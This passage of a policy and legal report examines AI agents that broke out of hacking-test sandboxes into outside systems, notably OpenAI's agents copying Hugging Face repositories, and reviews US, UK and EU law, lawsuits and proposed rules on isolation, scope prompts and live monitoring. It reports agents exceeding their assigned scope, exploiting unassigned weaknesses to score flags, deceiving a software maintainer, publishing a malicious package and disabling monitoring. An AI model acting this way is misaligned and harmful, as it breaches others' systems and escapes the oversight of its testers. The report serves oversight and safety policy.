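Liability is a harder objection to answer, because a developer that admits its agent broke in gives the victim the evidence it needs to sue. The developer's lawyers may advise it to wait. Google chose to keep quiet about Gemini's intrusions until September, which shows that a developer can see little reason to disclose them.

The companies could agree not to treat a prompt notice as an admission of fault, while leaving the victim free to claim for its losses. Their agreement couldn't bind prosecutors or customers, but the law could reward openness. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would require the department to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. OpenAI's experience is mildly encouraging. Hugging Face publicly thanked OpenAI for cooperating, though it might have reacted differently if the agents had destroyed something.

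The easiest objection to answer is that a disclosure agreement might look like collusion under competition law. Regulators are wary when rivals exchange information, especially about prices or product plans, but a notice about stolen credentials contains nothing of that kind. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law gave companies more explicit protection, but Congress let it lapse in 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so developers may want written reassurance from regulators before they sign.

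A company that spies on purpose would break the agreement, but having signed it would make it harder for the company to claim that the intrusion was an accident. If its agents were found in a rival's network, it would have to explain why it had sent no notice. It could say that it hadn't noticed the intrusion, as OpenAI truthfully could have until 20 July, but it would then be admitting that it had breached its duty to monitor.

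## What the law punishes and whether it deters

By 5 December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no prosecutor had publicly charged a developer over an intrusion by its agents. US hacking law punishes people who mean to get into somebody else's computer, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to. A developer that sent its agents in on purpose couldn't use lack of intent as a defence. Under civil law, developers can also be liable for carelessness, but Hugging Face, which has the best claim, hasn't sued.

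### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. It defines several offences whose elements overlap.

The relevant offences all involve a "protected computer", which covers practically any machine connected to the internet. For the basic offence, a prosecutor must show that the defendant obtained information by accessing one without authorisation or by going beyond what the owner had authorised. A stolen password doesn't count as authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, and ruled that people who are allowed to open a file don't commit this crime by using it for a bad purpose. This is one reason a breach of terms of service, as in most distillation disputes, is hard to prosecute as hacking.

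The access must also be intentional. Congress changed the wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, partly to avoid punishing people who access somebody else's files by mistake. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year, or five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000.

Other offences require damage, which the CFAA defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Someone who only copies a file may cause no damage in this sense. Loss is broader and includes what the victim reasonably spends investigating the intrusion and restoring its systems.

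Victims can sue for compensation or a court order, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they must show that the defendant violated the CFAA, so a civil case raises the same question of intent as a prosecution. They also cannot sue under the CFAA for negligent software design. A victim who hacks the attacker in return apparently commits a crime under the CFAA too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*.

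| Element | Staff send the agent in | The agent goes in on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, with the agent as a tool | Unsettled |
| No authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | No sign that any person meant it |
| Damage | Only if the agent alters or disrupts something | Same |
| Loss | The victim's response costs, at least | Same |
| Private suit | Available | Fails unless the victim can prove intent |

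The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly exploited a weakness to get into another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime, even if they used an agent to do it. If the target was a rival, the motive would probably be commercial advantage, which carries a longer sentence. Prosecutors could charge the company as well as its staff, but they would have difficulty proving who gave the order.

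### When no person meant the access

At a Senate hearing in September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on OpenAI's incidents. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the remark, along with several reasons why a prosecution would still be difficult.

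Companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, but no court has treated an AI agent as an employee or attributed an agent's intentions to its developer. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge under the law as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former department official, said an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

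Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a case is more plausible. They point to an offence for which the damage need only be reckless, and argue that a developer may be reckless if it switches off safeguards and gives a capable hacking model a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the offence still requires that a person "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Damage could also be hard to prove, because OpenAI's agents mostly copied things.

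The precedents have the same limitation, since they involve defendants who meant to access someone else's system. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he hadn't meant to cause the damage. Schneier asks how OpenAI's case differs, since the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped. It differs because Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI assigned its agents practice targets. In a civil case that Cohen and colleagues also cite, Porsche deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and caused damage it hadn't intended.

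A recent appeals ruling complicates the question of who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. In March, a federal district court barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon (Wu, 2026). On 5 August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for Perplexity. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon's computers through its agent, even if its users do. The court also urged caution in extending a criminal law to new technology.

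OpenAI could cite that caution, but the rest of the ruling may not help it. Perplexity's agent shopped on behalf of customers, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside customer. If an agent's user is the one who gains access, OpenAI was the only possible user in July.

### Whether earlier incidents change the answer

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke into another company's systems could say it didn't know they might do this. After several incidents, Kajunju thinks a repeat is "at a minimum knowing".

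There is some evidence for this argument. In the UK AI Security Institute's test with internet access left on, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, if the runs were independent, the chance of 100 more runs without any unsanctioned action would be about 1 in 5,000. A developer that knew this and did those 100 runs anyway would be practically certain that some agent would misbehave.

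But courts don't usually treat someone as intending a particular harm just because they were certain that such a harm would happen at some point over a large number of events. A construction company that builds enough towers can expect a worker to die eventually, but nobody calls the death intentional. Similarly, a developer that knows its agents sometimes attack outsiders still doesn't know which company they will attack, or when. Kajunju's argument is even weaker under the main federal offence, because Congress chose "intentionally" over "knowingly", so Bailey's view is more convincing there.

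Kajunju has a better case under California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or *causes* one to be accessed. A plaintiff might also argue wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defines as believing that something is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid finding out. But OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, which looks more like poor judgement than a deliberate effort not to know.

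Knowing about a particular intrusion would matter much more than general experience, because if staff knew their agents were inside a rival's network and left them there, the continued access would be intentional.

Earlier incidents probably matter most when the question is whether a developer was careless. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department could use existing laws against a company that tests its agents recklessly and causes substantial damage, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who hadn't put a lock on the cage.

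### Trade secrets

A rival's source code and training methods may be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing them a crime. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison for stealing them to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 years for ordinary commercial theft. Linwei Ding's conviction for commercial theft still stands. A company convicted of that offence can be fined up to the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided.

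Both crimes require a guilty state of mind, so an unintended intrusion would not normally qualify as either. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue, and a company can be liable under it for using a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, it acquired "by accident or mistake".

If an agent on a hacking test brings back a rival's private code, the developer may not be liable for the theft itself. But if its engineers realise what they have and use it, the owner can sue for its losses and the developer's gains. A court can add up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious conduct. The "reason to know" standard would also make it harder for a developer to escape liability by keeping its sandbox leaky and not asking where useful material came from. The owner would still have to prove that the developer used the secret, and xAI's case against OpenAI never reached that stage.

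### Negligence and contract

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable harm, but doesn't have to show intent. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that the more often agents break into other companies' systems, the easier it becomes to argue that an intrusion was foreseeable.

The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, thinks it already was. The ExploitGym paper, which has co-authors at OpenAI, had reported in May that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but only 120 counted, because it got the other 90 through weaknesses it hadn't been assigned. This is useful evidence, but finding another weakness in a practice target is very different from attacking another company. The warnings inside OpenAI in May and June are stronger evidence.

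Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself against a claim in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it wasn't at fault or that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

A harder problem for Hugging Face would be that California courts often refuse compensation in negligence cases for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The cost of a security team's week of work may count as such a loss. Evidence would also be a problem because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, the developer holds most of it. However, a lawsuit could force the developer to hand over transcripts.

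Contracts can avoid some of these difficulties because the two sides can agree in advance on who pays for what. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the terms between them might matter. Developers also have contracts with their evaluators, which could settle who pays when a test environment turns out to have an internet connection. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to require notice of any incident that starts in a supplier's environment and reaches theirs. But most of the known victims had no contract with the developer. In a discussion of an earlier AI bill, a reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that somebody always has to bear the loss, and that it is hard to justify leaving it with a blameless outsider when the developer was careless.

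### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime even without damage or theft, but only if the person intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised. A separate offence covers people who know they are acting without authority and are reckless about causing damage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that could cause serious cyber harm. Unlike the CFAA, the British act doesn't give victims a right to sue.

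A 2013 EU directive likewise requires member states to punish intentional hacking, and to hold companies liable when poor supervision lets someone under their authority commit the offence for their benefit. This second rule fits what happened in July better than anything in the CFAA, but it assumes a person committed the offence. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. Only individuals can claim under them, so a company like Hugging Face could not.

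### Enforcement since July

Hugging Face contacted the FBI about the attack, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Tucker reports that the FBI had not announced any investigation as of 24 September. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

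In June, before the attack, President Trump signed an executive order telling prosecutors to prioritize cases where someone used AI to hack, but the order doesn't change what they have to prove.

On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST argues that these people switched off safeguards and gave agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and doesn't seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

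LASST is suing under California's hacking and unfair competition laws, so the hacking law's use of "knowingly" rather than "intentionally" could matter. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling also covered California's hacking law, but state courts can interpret their own statutes differently.

The group must also show that it suffered an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says LASST bases its claim of injury on dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other work to brief officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one could succeed, but it is an indirect way to litigate a break-in at another company. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action for what he called "structural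 reasons". Business ties between Hugging Face and OpenAI may partly explain the inaction. No suit by Hugging Face or settlement between the companies has become public.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much larger case against OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, because he is suing for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and for public nuisance.

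The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It further alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Losing control of an agent need not mean that it broke into another company, but the allegations suggest that public lists of intrusions are far from complete.

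OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about the other developers, though none is known to have had an intrusion as large as July's.

Other officials are investigating OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over possible breaches of consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to its chief executive asking for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

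The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had also received such demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

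These inquiries avoid the problem of intent, but they mostly concern what the companies told their customers and the public. A company that had accurately described a dangerous test would be harder to accuse of deception. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it.

### Two calculations

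A company that is thinking about breaking into a rival on purpose has something to gain. If it cares only about money, it will go ahead when

gain > chance of being caught and punished × penalty.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a rival's training methods are worth $100 million to a company, and the fine for stealing them is three times that. If the company has a 5% chance of being caught and convicted, the expected penalty is $15 million, so the theft is profitable on average. It would lose money on average only if the chance were higher than one in three.

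Prison can deter managers when fines don't, because a company can treat a fine as a business cost, but a manager has to serve a prison sentence personally. Someone who stands to get a $1 million bonus from a successful theft might well be unwilling to risk a 5% chance of five years in prison. Better detection would help too, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does.

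A careless developer isn't choosing to break in. It is deciding how much to spend on a precaution, such as a better sandbox, which is worthwhile when

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

A precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. The American judge Learned Hand used a version of this comparison in 1947 to judge whether a barge's owner had been negligent when the barge broke loose. Suppose a properly isolated test environment costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious intrusion from 20% to 5%. If an intrusion would cost its victims $40 million, the test environment prevents an average of $6 million in harm a year, three times what it costs.

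The developer may not find the precaution worthwhile, because the harm falls on somebody else. If victims can recover only a tenth of their losses, the precaution saves the developer $600,000 a year and costs it $2 million. Full liability would make the developer count all of the victims' losses when deciding.

Longer prison sentences would do little here because the staff don't mean to break in and are unlikely to be convicted. Liability alone, though, is a weak deterrent to a spy. If the theft costs the victim $100 million and the spy has a 5% chance of having to repay it, the spy would pay $5 million on average for something worth $100 million.

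Current law may be far from the second calculation, as the penalties in California's suit show. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person misled, which could make the total far higher. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the fines.

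Both calculations also depend on somebody discovering the intrusion. If nine in ten accidental intrusions were never discovered, the precaution in the example would save the careless developer only $600,000 a year even under full liability, and the developer would again skip it. The developer could also lower its expected bill by not searching its records for intrusions.

### Proposals for developer liability

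The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, is the proposal that most directly addresses unintended intrusions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its effect would depend partly on whether victims had to prove that the developer was careless.

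Another bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs or failures to warn. The bill is a better fit for chatbots that harm their users than for July's attack, in which an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

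The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has drafted a model state law under which frontier developers would pay for catastrophic harms even if nobody could prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. This is called strict liability, and the law has traditionally applied it to people who keep dangerous animals such as tigers. The draft would also void contracts that force others, such as small evaluators, to cover a frontier developer's losses. But it covers catastrophes, and a repeat of the July incident would probably not qualify. The institute's alternative bill would treat models as products and let courts consider safety protocols and testing when deciding whether a model is defective (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

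The case for liability is strongest for intrusions, because the victim usually can't do much to reduce the risk and the developer can. A developer also knows more than any regulator about which precautions would work. Under strict liability, a court also doesn't have to decide what counts as a reasonable sandbox in a field that changes every few months.

One objection to liability is that developers would respond by testing less. A cyber evaluation can cause an expensive accident, while the harm from skipping it may appear much later and be hard to trace. The NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, asks how liability can avoid stifling genuine research and mentions safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions. The concern is valid, but developers can also reduce their liability by isolating the test environment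 from outside systems. A law could also limit liability to harm outside that environment, so that developers could still test agents' most harmful behaviour inside it.

The fear that liability would discourage disclosure is harder to dismiss, because other companies' lawyers will have noticed that complaints against OpenAI draw on its own disclosures. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood study, both of which OpenAI could have declined to produce. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that some of its agents could disable monitoring.

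*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation and other industries. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise companies to record their reasons for each decision to remove a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. That defence works if the analysis was sound, but a record that staff saw a warning and carried on, as OpenAI's staff did in June, helps the claimant.

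Lawmakers could offer developers legal protection in exchange for openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they published information about how they train their models (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)). A full shield would leave victims to cover their own losses and give developers less reason to take precautions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption" that he said the AI labs were asking for. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats deterrence, market incentives and quick relief for victims as separate approaches that lawmakers need to combine. A compensation fund could provide that relief even when nobody can prove fault.

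A more limited bargain would keep developers liable for the harm but make them pay much more if they hide it. If a concealed intrusion has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, a developer that cares only about money will come forward only if it would pay more than four times as much when caught hiding the intrusion as it would for admitting it.

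## Rules and agreements among developers to prevent intrusions

Lawsuits and reporting duties begin after an agent has broken into a system. Developers could also agree in advance on rules for running dangerous tests and for staying out of one another's networks. Several organisations have written rules for tests since July 2026, but no AI developer appears to have publicly promised not to send agents into a rival's systems.

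The lack of a promise not to break into other companies' systems may not mean much, since companies don't usually announce that they won't commit a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic's usage policies forbid people to use their models to break into computers without permission, but the companies wrote those policies mainly for customers. A developer can close a customer's account, but no outsider can cut off the developer's access to its own models. Its staff are bound by the law, their contracts and internal rules that the public rarely sees. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. Those controls should help prevent careless mistakes, but they should do less to stop a manager who wants the protections off.

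### Promises made since July

Most public commitments made since the attack on Hugging Face cover more than intrusions. On 3 August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders can't tell whether the framework limits which systems the models may access during a test.

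The letter Pacing the Frontier, also out by the end of August, calls for more coordination on putting safety ahead of speed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the frontier companies joined forces to sign it, while Anthropic says only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed. A slower pace might give developers more time to build good sandboxes, but a developer could follow the letter completely and still spy on a rival.

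The most specific rules come from Anthropic, which on 31 August asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Anthropic says it also follows these practices internally. Britain's AISI and the Australian government have since published advice that overlaps with Anthropic's list.

### Written limits on targets

Under this rule, every prompt for a hacking test states which machines the agent may attack, what it may do to them and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic wants testers to write the boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and could lead the model to treat real systems as fake.

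The rule might have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking the company whose name matched its practice target, because in Anthropic's replays an explicit prohibition from the operator ended the attacks. It would have done little to protect Hugging Face, whose attackers had identified their actions as out of scope.

AISI's July test shows how a partial list of limits can fail. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI's prompt identified the practice networks and listed several systems as off limits, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. Some agents then used the internet to open accounts, publish code and pressure a stranger. A good statement of scope therefore has to cover both the target and what the agent does on the way to it.

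A separate fix is needed to keep made-up company names from matching real ones. Irregular normally checks that the company doesn't exist, but people register new web addresses all the time, so it now recommends repeating the check before each run. Testers could also use address endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, but a model would then probably recognise the exercise as artificial.

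Outsiders could check this rule by reading a random sample of prompts from the developer's logs. This makes it the easiest of the rules to audit, although an agent may not follow a correct prompt.

### Verified network isolation

Anthropic now asks testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model itself, and testers must verify the set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. *Hardening high risk evals*, METR's guide to its own testing platform, proposes a similar default, in which a strict setting locks down the sandbox and the tester has to allow internet access explicitly or name the permitted sites.

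A working check would have prevented the accidents in Irregular's tests that depended on an internet connection nobody knew about. The Hugging Face case would have been harder to prevent, because OpenAI had blocked direct access and the agents got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory. A model attempting a trial escape might have found that flaw, but only if it had about as much time and computing power as the agents had in the real test.

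Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. This would have removed one of the main pressures on OpenAI's agents, but it would take a lot of work for a test like ExploitGym, whose creators can't easily tell which targets are impossible. Giving agents a way to quit would take less work.

An outside inspector could try to reach an external server from inside the sandbox, or run a standard escape test such as SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March to measure whether agents can break out of containers. A pass would apply only to the configuration tested that day. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had exploited, although none led to a break-in to an outside system.

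### Whether tests should connect to the internet

Claims Journal reported in August that technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malicious software under study can't harm anyone else. Some evaluators now want to relax that isolation for AI agents.

Irregular argues that tests should be realistic. Real attackers research their targets online, download tools and look for leaked passwords, so a model tested without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. A developer that trusted the result could release the model with too few safeguards. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". In its account of the accidents, Irregular also argued that controlled access is "at times critical". CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*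 reported this argument alongside criticism of the security of companies' sandbox designs.

The July attack gives this argument some support, because a fully sealed test would not have shown that the agents could find and use Hugging Face's exposed logins.

The main argument for isolating agents is what happened when AISI deliberately left their internet access on. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Neither the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive nor anyone else the agents approached had agreed to take part in the test.

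Tests without internet access can also be very informative. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest practice network, which was enough to show that the model was dangerous. A test with internet access might have shown more.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Bloomberg that it was too late to "put this genie back in the box" because models are already being tested online, intentionally or not. That is a fair description of the summer, but past leaks are a poor reason to leave future tests connected to the internet.

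Most of the organisations involved now isolate tests by default and allow internet access only as an exception. AISI says its teams must justify it. Anthropic decides case by case, depending on whether the tester can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope. Even Irregular has been more cautious in practice than in its argument. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the company had cut off internet access entirely until it had a new way to contain the models.

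A frozen copy of useful websites, planted with fake leaked passwords, could provide much of the realism. The copy would have to sit inside the sandbox with no internet connection of its own, because Artifactory was also meant to be a safe substitute for the internet.

The dispute had apparently produced no joint industry standard by early December. Irregular promised a white paper on best practice, and OpenAI said it would contribute and bring together other developers, evaluators and national AI institutes. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, but AISI is not seeking to make them compulsory.

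The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, is the most immediately usable guidance for testers so far. It recommends anticipating how agents could misuse their tools, giving agents credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

### Live monitoring of tests

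Anthropic asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during a test, using software configured with the test's scope. If the model leaves that scope, the software ends the run and alerts a person. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect. Previously, it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

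Live monitoring might have stopped Mythos 5 while it was trying to open a PyPI account, well before it published the malicious package. It could also have shortened AISI's incident, in which the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July but AISI's general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

Irregular explains that real incidents are hard to detect during hacking tests because the agent is supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software flags much of its legitimate work. Real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, usually after hundreds of steps. If a monitor caught every real incident and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other runs, it would still produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs with one real incident.

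Staff may start to ignore alarms if they have to investigate each one. But if the software ends every flagged run, the tester loses about 1% of its results, which seems acceptable. Isolation also makes monitoring easier, because any outside traffic from a sealed test is a warning sign, whereas in a connected test the monitor has to determine what the traffic is for.

An outsider could check the monitoring by staging a harmless escape and timing the response. AISI already does something similar, and in July it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The test should include the staff as well as the software, because OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June but people let the run continue.

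### Stopping another company's agent

There seems to be no agreed way for a company to stop a rival's agent that has broken into its systems. An agreement could require each developer to accept urgent requests at any hour, check that they are genuine, and pause the agents involved before arguing about fault. Without that check, a competitor or criminal could use false requests to disrupt a legitimate service.

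The victim would first have to know which developer to call. Developers could label their agents' traffic to identify themselves, but the July agents worked from a Modal customer's application, so a label on OpenAI's own connections would not have reached Hugging Face. This rule probably wouldn't have stopped that attack in time.

A company could also post a standard notice on its systems telling AI agents to stay out. Website owners already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay out of certain pages, and compliance is voluntary. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, a notice of this kind kept the model out much more often, but not always. The four Opus runs are therefore the cases that such a notice would most likely have prevented, but companies would still need access controls.

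Stopping one developer's agents may not end an incident if other developers' agents are involved. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI. An outsider could test the developers' arrangement with unannounced drills, which should involve more than one developer.

### Standards for third-party evaluators

Evaluators often work quickly, which leaves little time to inspect the test environment. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. A standard could require the developer and the evaluator to sign a description of the set-up, including internet access, and to agree on who stops a run and who reports a problem. This would probably have exposed the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's July incidents, because the two companies would have had to write down whether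 the test had internet access.

Developers can enforce such a standard by refusing to supply models to evaluators that don't meet it. Anthropic resumed its external cyber tests only with its new practices in place, and OpenAI said in August that it would review its own requirements for isolation, credentials, monitoring and notification. But different rules from every developer would burden small evaluators, and developers would be setting the terms for the people who are supposed to judge their models. RUSI (2026), a report by a British defence and security think tank with support from Google, instead proposes a shared framework with common levels of access and secure ways of providing it.

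An independent body could inspect evaluators and approve those that meet the standard. Britain's NCSC already approves companies to test the security of government systems. Approval would not guarantee that an evaluator's agents stay away from real targets. AISI's agents targeted real people even though it had experienced staff and government backing.

### A pledge against deliberate intrusion

In the simplest pledge, a developer would promise that nobody working for it will send an agent into another developer's systems without permission, or leave one there after noticing it. The pledge should also ban using anything an agent brings back by accident. The first promise would not have prevented any publicly known intrusion, because none was a deliberate attack by one developer on another. The ban would have applied to the four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging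 Face.

An auditor could check for stolen files, but can't prove that nobody gave an order. The victim could supply digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from its files, and the auditor could search the other developer's storage for matches without seeing the files themselves. This would detect exact copies of code or weights, but not a training method that an engineer had read and remembered.

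### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

Governments have tried a pledge of this kind. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover other spying, so it would not have prohibited the huge theft of US government personnel records that had become public that June, which American officials blamed on China.

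The two countries also promised to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. They set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was to meet twice a year. The agreement did not provide for inspections or penalties. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the same rule against commercial theft.

The best-known evidence that intrusions fell comes from FireEye, an American security company. In June 2016 it reported on 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The groups' activity had fallen by about 90% in two years. The attacks did not stop at once, however. CrowdStrike, another security company, saw attempts against seven of its customers in the first weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

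The agreement probably doesn't explain the whole decline, which FireEye dates to mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 it was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped military hackers from doing private work.

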